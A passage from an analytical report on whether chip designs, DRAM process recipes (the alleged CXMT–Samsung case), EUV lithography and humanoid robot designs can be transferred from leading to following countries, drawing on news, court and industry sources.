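A chip's layout is tied to one process, which protects the leader only if making a new layout is hard. An AI that can lay out a chip in hours could take stolen logic code and fit it to the follower's process. The leader would then keep only the advantage of its better factories.

A later Design Conductor project suggests that this is realistic. Krishna and colleagues asked the agent for an encryption circuit on an FPGA, and then for the same circuit with the ASAP7 kit. A central component that worked well on the FPGA would have been slow in ASAP7, so the agent divided the work into a chain of 60 short steps. In design software, the FPGA version ran at 1 GHz and the ASAP7 version at 3.2 GHz. The whole job took roughly two days, about four times as long as the first processor. Krishna and colleagues say that restructuring a circuit like this would take human engineers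 considerable effort and introduce errors.

The circuit was small and regular, and the agent's instructions specified which component to change. A complete AI processor also has memory and communication blocks that someone would have to replace with versions for the new process. Still, the agent changed the logic to suit the technology, which is harder than redoing a layout.

Confidentiality would not stop the follower for long either. Cui and colleagues could not show a modern process design kit to their agents, but they note that an organisation free to share one could use the same method. A Chinese foundry could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its kit to anyone outside the company. The follower would also need design software, which governments can restrict.

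Faster layout shortens only part of the schedule. Tesla's AI5 was taped out in the spring and summer of 2026, and Musk is aiming for volume production around the middle of 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*. Making masks, then producing and testing samples, can take about a year, even for a company working with two of the world's best foundries. Faisal also reports that a shortage of 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC could delay large-scale use in Tesla's cars until 2028.

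### How much the follower's process loses

The same logic can run much faster on one manufacturing process than on another. Cui and colleagues' original core, before the agents changed it, runs at about 70 MHz on the 130-nanometre process and at 1.02 GHz on the 16-nanometre one, nearly fifteen times as fast. Those processes are many generations apart, so the difference in speed between current Chinese and Taiwanese processes is much smaller.

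Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-documented case of a move from a Taiwanese foundry to a Chinese one. TSMC made the Ascend 910 on a 7-nanometre process until US export controls stopped it in 2020. Huawei then redesigned the chip for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, and the new version, the 910B, appeared in technical documents in 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used Huawei's specifications to compare the two chips. The table shows that comparison, along with the sizes that Tom's Hardware reported.

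| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Peak performance, trillion operations per second | 320 | 400 |
| Area of the main chip, mm² | 456 | 665 |
| Chips that fit on one wafer | 120 | about 77 |

CSET calculated the figure of 120, and the 77 is an estimate made by a similar method. A *wafer* is a disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many chips at once.

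Peak performance rose by a quarter from the 910 to the 910B, partly because Huawei changed how it counts operations. The 910 would reach 340 teraflops under the new method, so the real gain was about 18 per cent, mostly from a higher clock rate. If every chip worked, a wafer of 910Bs would provide about a quarter less peak performance than a wafer of 910s. A lower yield of 910Bs could make the gap much larger. CSET thinks Huawei used fewer cores because SMIC had either low yields or too little capacity.

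This comparison has a serious weakness because the photographed 910B may not have come from SMIC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, TechInsights found a 910B that TSMC had made. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei violated export controls to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend chips from TSMC, which could go into either the 910B or the later 910C. If TSMC made the photographed chip, its larger area reflects Huawei's design changes, such as six times as much shared memory, and reveals little about SMIC.

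The two years Huawei needed are also hard to interpret. CSET takes them as evidence that the controls slowed Huawei down, but Huawei was improving the chip at the same time, and SMIC was still developing its process. AI might have shortened the redesign considerably without helping SMIC make the chips any sooner.

The gap has widened since then. TSMC has moved on to 3- and 2-nanometre processes, while Chinese AI chips still depend mainly on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines. No public study compares the same AI chip made on both companies' processes, but TSMC's advertised figures for its own processes give a rough idea of the difference. TSMC said that its 5-nanometre process fits about 1.8 times as much logic into the same area as its 7-nanometre process and uses about 30 per cent less power at the same speed. It said that its main 3-nanometre process fits about 1.6 times as much logic as the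 5-nanometre one and uses about a third less power.

If SMIC's process is as good as TSMC's old 7-nanometre one, a 3-nanometre design moved to SMIC would need nearly three times the area for its logic (1.8 × 1.6 ≈ 2.9) and about twice the power. These estimates use a manufacturer's best-case numbers. Memory shrinks less than logic between processes, so the area of a whole chip would grow by less. The follower could also run the chip more slowly to save power.

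The extra area can make a large AI chip too big to print in one piece. Suppose half of a 500-square-millimetre chip is logic, and the other half stays the same size after the move. The logic would grow from 250 to about 720 square millimetres, and the whole chip to about 970. Current lithography machines can print a chip of at most about 858 square millimetres, so engineers would have to split the design in two and connect the pieces.

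Huawei may be good at joining several chips in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging* suggests that Chinese companies might be level with TSMC at this, and could use it to get close to the performance of newer processes. Each package would use more silicon and electricity. A follower with plenty of factories could accept that, but the silicon would have to come from the 7-nanometre-class lines that fifteen Chinese companies are already competing for.

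## Copying the recipes and machines that make chips

A follower could try to copy a better manufacturing process instead of adapting each stolen chip design to its own factories. South Korean prosecutors say ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) did this with a Samsung process. CXMT, founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It allegedly obtained both written instructions and engineers who had used them, so the case is a good test of whether process knowledge can be transferred between companies.

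### What a process recipe contains

DRAM stores each bit of data as a charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. A factory makes billions of these pairs by repeating a short cycle. It lays a thin film on the wafer, coats the film with photoresist (a chemical that reacts to light), prints a pattern in the photoresist, and etches away the film that the remaining photoresist doesn't cover. Between these steps it cleans the wafer, heats it, or fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts.

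A layout gives only the outlines of the shapes in each layer, and the process recipe specifies how to make them. Memory makers call this recipe a Process Recipe Plan, and TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* describes Samsung's as a list of about 600 steps with the temperatures and pressures for each. The details in dispute also include gas flow ratios and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*.

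Engineers can't choose these settings one at a time because the steps affect each other. If one film comes out slightly too thick, the next etch needs longer to cut through it, and the extra time may widen the hole until it touches the one beside it. Heating the wafer late in the process makes ions from a much earlier step spread further into the silicon. Some films pull on the wafer and bend it, so the next pattern no longer lines up with the last. A recipe of 615 steps contains nearly 190,000 pairs of steps, and engineers have to find the minority that matter.

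Small losses at each step also compound. If each of 600 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, about 55 per cent of the chips would survive, compared with about 94 per cent if each step ruined one in 10,000.

### How a factory raises its yield

Engineers inspect wafers between steps, test the finished chips and map where on each wafer the faulty ones were. A ring of faulty chips near the edge of every wafer may mean that gas flows unevenly in one machine. To check, the engineers split a batch of wafers and change one setting for half of them. A wafer usually takes two or three months to pass through a memory factory, so they may wait that long to see the full effect.

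Dust and other random defects remain even when every setting is right. A simple model gives the yield as

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Levi Li of the trade publication DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that a DDR5 memory chip from CXMT measured 67 square millimetres. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, the model gives a yield of 51 per cent for a chip of that size. With a tenth as many defects, the yield is 94 per cent. Real memory chips do better because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

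A recipe helps a factory choose its machine settings but helps much less with D, which depends on how clean the building is, how worn the machines are and how well the staff maintain them. A factory that copies a recipe therefore still has to find its own faults.

### From memory to a written recipe

*Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания* (Dexter, 2026) summarises a report by the South Korean outlet NoCut News on court documents about a plan called Project Hefei. Prosecutors say that CXMT drew up the plan in August 2016, a few months after its founding. CXMT expected to have Samsung's recipe by September and key Samsung engineers by October, and planned to start production quickly.

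According to the prosecutors, CXMT first tried to reproduce Samsung's 18-nanometre process from the experience of former Samsung employees, but this was not enough. It had a production plan that named suppliers and machine models only after it allegedly obtained Samsung's documents.

Jeon, a former Samsung manager who worked at CXMT, testified that CXMT's first recipe was poor, according to 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, an article based on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Park, an engineer who had worked on the 18-nanometre process, then joined from Samsung. Investigators say Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016. After Park arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

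Prosecutors told the appeal court that the recipe had grown from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired an expert, according to the ZDNet Korea report *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026). The report describes the expert as an ion implantation specialist, but Chae's article for the news site Wikitree calls Park a process architect, so the expert and Park may be different people. Either way, the recipe gained 79 steps that CXMT's existing engineers had not supplied.

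Collins's laser builders had written accounts but nobody who had done the work. If the prosecutors are right, CXMT had experienced people and still needed a written account, because hundreds of exact settings are hard to remember, even for someone who knows why each one matters. The notes came with an engineer who could explain them, so the case doesn't show what CXMT could have done with the notes alone.

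### What the courts have decided

An appeals court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung department head who ran CXMT's first development team, to six years in prison and fined him 200 million won. In February 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on whether he acquired, used and disclosed trade secrets.

Jeon's case examined CXMT's use of the recipe in more detail. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years, finding that he had taken part in a conspiracy and had used Samsung's technology knowing it was leaked. The Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years on 22 October 2026. It said he had gathered information on equipment investment but had not worked directly on development, and that he was helping to establish the facts as a witness in another CXMT case. Both sides had seven days to appeal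 to the Supreme Court.

Jeon's testimony is useful, but he had a stake in it, because he denied everything at his first trial and had reason to cooperate on appeal. He first said that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory and later that they could not. He also said that he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself, having worked only on processes down to 40 nanometres at Samsung. He was "100 per cent" sure that the recipe was Samsung's, partly because CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018, which he argued no company would do without a proven recipe. But a company with patient government investors might have taken that risk.

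The cases against most of the others are unresolved. Prosecutors charged three members of CXMT's second development team in October 2025. Chen and Hsiao reported in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that the team allegedly tested and validated the process for mass production. In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against ten people. Most of the defendants say they didn't know the recipe was stolen, and that engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. Park is in China and wanted by Interpol, so no court has tested the account of the notebook against him.

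Prosecutors put the match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's at 98.2 per cent, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025). This would be strong evidence of copying, but factories with matching documents can still have different yields. Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained technology from SK hynix, another South Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor in 2020.

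Their estimate of the damage, 5 trillion won (about $3.6 billion) in lost revenue for Samsung in 2024, should be treated with more caution. It exceeds CXMT's entire revenue that year, which was about $3.3 billion according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. The estimate must therefore include more than sales that went to CXMT, perhaps the effect of extra supply on prices.

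Prosecutors say much of Samsung's process knowledge reached CXMT in documents, while the defendants say it came from what engineers remembered. The difference is crucial to whether the defendants are guilty. It also affects who benefits from a leader's technology, mainly because stealing documents is easier than hiring away a team of engineers.

### How long production took

| Date | Event | Basis |
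|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Park copies Samsung's recipe by hand | Allegation |
| July–August 2018 | CXMT due to begin trial production of engineering samples | Trade press |
| 2018 | CXMT places the 1.5 trillion won equipment order | Jeon's testimony |
| 2020 | CXMT makes 40,000 wafers a month on a 19-nanometre process | Published capacity figure |
| 2023 | CXMT mass-produces 18-nanometre DRAM | Prosecutors |
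| End of 2025 | CXMT's capacity reaches about 265,000 wafers a month | Analysts' estimate |

In July 2018, nearly two years after the alleged plan, CXMT was still preparing to make samples. SemiMedia's *Changxin launched production for the first DRAM which independently developed by China* (2018) reported that the company had 300 machines and would begin trial production that summer. Its output then grew more slowly than planned. AnandTech's *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* gave a target of 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2020, three times the capacity that Wikipedia's *ChangXin Memory Technologies* gives for that year.

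Reports disagree about when CXMT began mass production, partly because they use process names loosely. Tom's Hardware dates 17-nanometre shipments to 2022 and a move to "10nm-class" production to 2023, but that class covers processes from 10 to 19 nanometres and so already includes 17. TechInsights (2017) described Samsung's 18-nanometre memory as the first 10-nanometre-class DRAM. Different reports also seem to describe the same CXMT process as 17, 18 and 18.5 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules* suggests one reason to prefer the largest number, since US export controls apply to finer processes.

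CXMT appears to have been making 19-nanometre DRAM in quantity by 2020 and to have begun mass-producing its 18-nanometre generation in 2023. Some reports give 2024 instead, but that date may refer to DDR5, a newer type of memory. CXMT started mass-producing DDR5 late that year, according to TrendForce's *Decoding CXMT* (2025).

If the disputed recipe first entered mass production in 2023, CXMT took about seven years to put it to use, while Samsung had developed the process in five. If the 19-nanometre line already used much of the recipe, as the timing of the 2018 equipment order might suggest, CXMT took closer to four years.

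The recipe may have saved CXMT time despite these two figures. Samsung had decades of experience with earlier generations when it began its five years of work. Jeon testified that CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. CXMT spent much of its time building a factory and assembling a workforce, so a company with a working DRAM plant should have been able to use the recipe sooner.

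### What CXMT needed besides the recipe

CXMT also had a legal source of technology in Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's managers have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and the company licensed a large set of Qimonda's former patents in 2019. One important idea was to bury the wires that switch the transistors in trenches below the surface, which makes each memory cell smaller. CXMT started from Qimonda's 46-nanometre-class version of this design and shrank it.

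CXMT also needed people to help it use the Qimonda documents. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had worked on the technology for 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. Wang and colleagues think he could tell CXMT's engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to get a laboratory cell into volume production, but nobody has measured how much time he saved. CXMT's success can't be credited to one stolen recipe, because Qimonda, Samsung and CXMT's own research all contributed.

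Money mattered at least as much. Hefei's government investment funds supplied 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of the project. By the time CXMT reported its first annual profit, in 2025, it had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, roughly 5 billion dollars. Samsung is said to have spent 1.6 trillion won, about 1.1 billion dollars, on developing the 18-nanometre process. CXMT's losses had other causes, including its own research and low memory prices, but getting the recipe for free would still have saved only a small part of the cost of becoming a memory maker.

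CXMT could also buy the machines the recipe required. Its expansion relied on ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and the American equipment companies Applied Materials and KLA. Samsung used largely the same suppliers, and its 18-nanometre process did not need the newest kind of lithography. Settings for one machine are a good starting point for another of the same model, but Tom's Hardware points out that engineers still have to adjust them because tools and materials differ between factories.

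Another Chinese memory company, Fujian Jinhua, had to stall its plans for mass production after the United States cut it off from American chipmaking equipment in October 2018. CXMT kept access to many foreign tools during the same years. Jinhua had been developing DRAM with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes how an employee of the American memory maker Micron took about 900 confidential files to UMC. UMC later admitted trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, while a US court acquitted Jinhua.

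Export controls now make CXMT's path harder to repeat at the frontier. CXMT says it has validated a prototype of a new DRAM process whose memory cells take up a third less area. *中 CXMT '4F² D램'에 의문⋯전문가 "양산 가능성 의심"* (황, 2026) reports that the analyst Roh Geun-chang doubts mass production is close. As far as he knows, KLA and other leading makers of measuring and inspection equipment have not supplied the tools he expects such a production line to need. Smaller cells leave less room for error, so a factory without good measurements struggles to find out why its chips fail.

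### Copying a lithography machine

The most advanced processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML sells the machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, much shorter than the light used in older machines, so it can print finer patterns. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

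Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and Huawei helped coordinate the wider project. The engineers had studied ASML's technology and used parts from its older machines, bought second-hand. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

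Precise optics were the main obstacle. A former ASML engineer may know what a mirror has to do without knowing how to polish one, because ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Hiring from ASML therefore brings only part of the knowledge needed to build the machine, and ASML's suppliers have the rest. CXMT could avoid this problem by buying complete machines and using the recipe to set them.

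Generating the light is progress, but the remaining work may take longer than building the prototype did. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019. China's engineers may need much less time because they know the approach works and can examine parts of a successful machine. Even on the 2030 estimate, a first working chip would come about five years after the prototype. To match ASML's customers, a factory would then need many reliable machines, each printing well over a hundred wafers an hour.

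### How well the process works at CXMT

CXMT can now make memory on a very large scale. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 7.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Son and colleagues. Cho (2026) reported in *"We'll Pay Five Times Your Annual Salary"… China's CXMT Targets Samsung Nix* that the share has since reached 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000.

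CXMT's factories still get less memory from each wafer than its competitors' do. Wang and colleagues estimate that its cost per bit of DDR5 is more than 30 per cent above that of the three leading companies. In 2025 it had 11 to 13 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity but shipped only 9 per cent of the bits, so each unit of its capacity produced perhaps 70 to 80 per cent as much memory as the world average. Its older process explains some of this gap, and lower yield may explain more. CXMT's high profits in 2026 come mainly from a memory shortage that has raised prices across the industry. In 2023, when prices were low and its 18-nanometre production was starting, its cost of sales was more than twice its revenue.

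The gap is wider for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that AI processors need. CXMT's yield for HBM3E, one generation behind the newest type, is 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, according to a Reuters report cited in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026). At those yields, CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to get the same number of working ones.

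Stacking magnifies small differences in how often each layer succeeds, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each is equally likely to succeed, a yield of 25 per cent means that each layer succeeds 84 per cent of the time, while a yield of 70 per cent means that each succeeds 96 per cent of the time. CXMT may thus be closer to SK hynix in skill than in final yield, although the difference in output is still real.

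Samsung's process was not portable to CXMT in 2016, if "portable" means transferable with modest extra cost and delay. CXMT needed at least four years and several billion dollars to reach substantial production, even with experienced engineers and, if the prosecutors are right, the recipe. But the case is also evidence that process knowledge can leave the company that developed it. CXMT learned to make memory that customers buy in large quantities, and it now has 7,491 research staff working on later generations. According to The Investor, it also announced mass production of LPDDR6, a new standard for phone memory, before Samsung or SK hynix had publicly confirmed theirs, with the chips intended for a Xiaomi phone due in September 2026.

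A follower that already had a similar plant would probably do better. CXMT in 2026 could try a stolen recipe on existing lines, with staff who know how to trace faults, and might need months for work that took years in its first factory. That advantage would be much smaller if the recipe required EUV machines, because the follower wouldn't have any.

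## Robot designs: parts, suppliers and control software

A humanoid robot is easier to copy than a memory chip in one respect, because its maker buys many of the parts from other companies. A rival that takes the robot apart can often read the supplier's name on a motor or camera and order the same model. If nobody will sell the rival a part, it has to learn to make one, which is much harder for some parts than others.

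### What a purchased robot reveals

Most of a robot's cost is in its joints. Each joint has an *actuator*, a unit that combines a motor with gears or a screw. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026). The table lists McKinsey's cost estimate for each group of parts, alongside what engineers could learn by dismantling a robot they had bought.

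| Part | Share of parts cost | What engineers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 5–10% | Almost everything, since they can measure shapes and identify materials |
| Motors, gears and screws | 40–60% | Dimensions and materials, but little about heat treatment or grinding |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Types and positions, but not how to calibrate the force sensors |
| Onboard computers | 10–15% | Which chips to buy, but not how to make them |
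| Batteries | 5–10% | Cell type and wiring, which is enough because suitable cells are on sale |
| Control software | Not included | How the robot behaves, and the code itself if its protection fails |

The structure is the easiest part to copy. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells a report on the industry, says the car industry's methods of casting and machining light parts carry over almost unchanged. Most motors are not much harder, because an engineer can unwind one and count the turns of wire, and factories already make similar motors in large numbers for electric cars. The tiny motors in robot fingers are an exception. Cheung (2025) reports in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* that a Swiss, a German and an American company together have more than 70 per cent of the world market for them.

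*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) cites financial analysts who found only a few robot parts that industry can't yet mass-produce: planetary roller screws, touch sensors, and sensors that measure force and twist in every direction. McKinsey also expects shortages of harmonic gears and magnets.

### Gears and screws

A motor turns too fast and too weakly to move a knee, so a *reducer* lowers the speed and increases the turning force. Many humanoid joints use a harmonic reducer, which has a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside. The cup sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which bends the cup so that its teeth meet the ring's at two opposite points. If the cup has n teeth and the ring has m, the motor turns n/(m − n) times for each turn of the joint, or 100 times if the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202.

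Each turn of the motor bends the cup twice, so at 3,000 turns a minute the cup bends 360,000 times an hour. A rival can count the teeth, measure their curve and analyse the steel, but can't easily tell how the maker heated and cooled the cup or removed the small scratches from which cracks grow. A copy might run well for a week but break after six months, so only long tests would show whether it will last.

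The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems leads the market for harmonic reducers. VerWey puts its share at 80 per cent, and Cheung puts it at about 85 per cent for 2023. Cheung also gives 15 per cent to China's Leaderdrive, which would leave nothing for the smaller makers he mentions, so these figures are only approximate. But they show that a Chinese company has learned to make harmonic reducers and sell them in quantity.

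China is further behind in the planetary roller screw, which turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. Several threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. The rollers touch the shaft and nut along many threads at once, so a small screw can carry a heavy load. A roller with slightly oversized threads takes more than its share of the load and wears out early, so makers grind the threads very precisely, which is slow. Humanoid.guide estimates that these screws account for about a fifth of a humanoid's parts cost and expects thread-grinding capacity to limit production until 2027 or 2028. In 2023, China imported four out of every five it used, according to Cheung.

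The machines that make these parts are another constraint. Cheung cites a Chinese manufacturer's chief scientist, who said that China already makes over 80 per cent of its heavy-duty reducers, the type used in hips and legs. But China imports around 90 per cent of the equipment for making them, mostly from Japan. The United States gets its grinding machines mainly from Germany, Taiwan and Japan, according to The Body Problem, a newsletter on robotics. The governments of those countries could therefore affect how fast the leader or the follower expands.

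Designers can avoid some scarce parts. McKinsey notes that cycloidal gears, in which a lobed disc rolls around inside a ring, need less precision than harmonic gears and are easier to make in quantity. An AI that knew which machines a factory had could design a robot that those machines could make. The design could then be built in more places, though the robot might be heavier or move less precisely.

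### Force sensors and magnets

A six-axis force sensor measures how hard something pushes and twists a robot's wrist. It contains a piece of metal that bends very slightly and gauges that turn the bending into electrical signals. Each push affects several gauges at once, so the robot uses a table of 36 numbers to calculate the forces from the signals. Sensors differ slightly, so each one needs its own table, which the maker finds by applying known loads. A rival that copied the metal part exactly would still need the calibration equipment and the skill to use it.

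Sources disagree about how far China has come in making these sensors. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) wrote in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that China still relies heavily on Western imports. Cheung reports that the Chinese company Link-touch had over 70 per cent of China's market for six-axis sensors in humanoids in 2024. Both could be right if humanoid makers accept cheaper sensors than other users do, or if the most precise ones are still imported.

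The United States is at a disadvantage in magnets. Strong motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China has 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make them, compared with 3 per cent each for Japan and the United States, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. In April 2025 Elon Musk complained that Chinese export restrictions had affected production of Optimus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. China's control over exports is a more immediate problem than the world's supply of rare earths, which is sufficient for robots at present. Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* calculates that factories would have to build about 26 million humanoids a year to need as much of the scarcest rare earths as electric cars do now.

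### The cost without Chinese suppliers

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 from suppliers elsewhere, according to the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost the same figures, $46,000 and $131,000, for the second generation of Optimus. At those prices, a billion dollars would buy parts for about 21,700 robots with Chinese suppliers, or 7,600 without them.

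SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* found that a simpler machine, a robot arm, also costs more to build in the United States, about 2.2 times as much as an identical one in China. Wages, subsidies and order sizes affect both ratios, so neither measures know-how alone. American costs would probably fall if companies there ordered parts in large numbers.

Humanoids made with parts from Chinese suppliers can still be expensive. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market* estimates that the third generation of Optimus costs more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026, and that the hands account for nearly a fifth of the parts cost.

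*Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecasts that China's share will be nearly 70 per cent in 2026. It also reports that US regulators announced plans in July 2026 to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids. The restrictions might protect American robot makers from Chinese competition, but they would not give them another source of cheap parts.

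Because of these costs, an American AI might design an excellent robot that American factories could build only at two or three times the Chinese price. If the design leaked to China, Chinese factories would build more of the robots than American factories for the same money.

### Robots that AI has designed

People have built robot bodies designed by AI, but these are much simpler than a humanoid. Northwestern University's *Instant evolution* (2023) describes a program that started with a block that couldn't move and produced a walking robot in 26 seconds on a laptop. In simulation the robot covered half its body length per second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Creating robots from scratch with AI*. The researchers printed a mould, cast the body in silicone rubber and pumped air into it to make it walk.

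A later Northwestern project used parts closer to those of an ordinary robot. Each module had stubby limbs, a motor, a battery and a computer, according to IFLScience's *These robots evolved in an AI simulation*. A program simulated different combinations of the modules, kept the best, varied them and repeated the process. The researchers then built some of the best designs. At Duke University, a system called Text2Robot turns a written request into a 3D-printable body, and then into a robot that moves.

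Language models can also help search for robot designs. In *RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes changes to a modular robot. The system trains each new body to move over a particular terrain, scores it, and returns the result to the model for the next attempt.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can find body shapes quickly, and anyone with a 3D printer and the right motors could build the designs. But researchers chose the motors or modules in advance, and the hardest manufacturing problems lie inside those parts. The AI did not have to design a gearbox that lasts for years or a hand that can thread a cable.

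### Humanoids with free designs

Some groups publish their complete designs, so nobody needs to steal them. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, which researchers at the University of California released in 2025, costs less than $5,000 to build from 3D-printed parts and components available online. The researchers used cycloidal gears because printed plastic is weaker than metal. Stanford University's ToddlerBot, from the same year, is about half a metre tall and costs under $6,000. Its motors and computer account for about 90 per cent of that cost, so a builder with the free files still has to buy the most expensive parts.

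Both designs are portable because their makers avoided parts that are hard to get. In return, they had to accept small, weak robots. A plastic gearbox would probably not last long in a factory robot that lifted 30 kilograms all day.

K-Scale Labs, a California company, tried to sell a larger humanoid with an open design and closed in November 2025 after it failed to raise enough money. Anyone could use its files, but a manufacturer would still have needed tooling, suppliers and customers. Free designs may do more for companies that already have production lines, though one company's failure is weak evidence of this, especially when many robot makers lose money. TrendForce reports that China's government promotes open-source frameworks so that Chinese companies don't repeat each other's research.

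### Withholding the control software

A robot's body is of little use without software to control it, and better AI would help most with that software. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese robot maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If a new model doubled the work each robot did, the model's owner would gain as much as if it had built twice as many robots.

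The owner of this software could protect it by encrypting the code so that only a key in the robot's chip unlocks it. The owner could also design the robot to work only with its own AI model, or run part of that model on a server so that a rival who bought the robot would receive the model's instructions but not the whole model.

Some of the control software has to run on the robot itself. McKinsey notes that humanoids coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often adjusting them about a thousand times a second. If a message to a server and back takes 30 milliseconds, the robot has to make about 30 adjustments before the answer arrives, and it might fall over if it waited. Slower tasks, such as working out what "clear the table" requires, can tolerate the delay. Cheung describes designs that send only this kind of large-scale reasoning to the cloud.

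Someone who has the robot can attack the encryption for as long as they like, and one successful attack may unlock every robot of that type. Keeping the slower reasoning on a server is safer, because a thief would have to break into the company to steal it. The company can also refuse service to a stolen or copied robot. However, an army or a large factory may not want machines that a foreign company can switch off.

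### Running another model on a copied body

A follower might not need the leader's software. It could copy the robot's body, measure the weight of each limb and the friction in each joint, and build a simulation of it. It could then train its own AI to control the robot in the simulation, and engineers could correct the remaining errors on a real robot.

Chinese companies already use their own models in their own robots. UBTech's robots at a Zeekr car factory ran a model based on DeepSeek R1, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer. MERICS describes a general robot model from AgiBot and separate models from Galbot for grasping, navigation and shop work. But MERICS thinks Chinese companies still lack the general-purpose models that American companies have.

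Chinese robot makers can also use free American models. VerWey reports that Nvidia and Meta release open robot models hoping developers will build on their software, and Cheung lists Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot among the Chinese companies that train with Nvidia's software. Withholding one company's software therefore achieves little if another company gives away software that is nearly as good.

Nvidia's hardware is harder to replace. MERICS says most major Chinese humanoid makers work with Nvidia products, including onboard computers that US export controls have not focused on so far. SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree's G1 contains no American parts, but MERICS names Unitree among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, which Unitree may use in other models or versions. A follower may therefore be able to build a humanoid without American chips, but with less computing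 power.

Training data may also protect the leader for longer than encryption does. Robots need recordings of touch, movement and vision, which are scarce and expensive to collect. A company that runs thousands of robots through its server can train on data from all of them, including those built in another country. The follower may have more factories where it could collect data, although Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that Chinese developers often struggle to get that data.

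A copied robot body can last for years, so a follower whose model is worse at first could install better software as its AI improved, without rebuilding the robot. Withholding software would give the leader an advantage only while its models stayed ahead.

### Engineers beside the production line

The follower's factories might also improve the design. If a gear fails, an engineer who works beside the production line can examine it that afternoon, try a different tolerance and have new parts within days. VerWey writes that robot makers find it slow and expensive to work out whether a part failed because of fatigue, its surroundings or a poor fit. Working from another continent would make this diagnosis slower.

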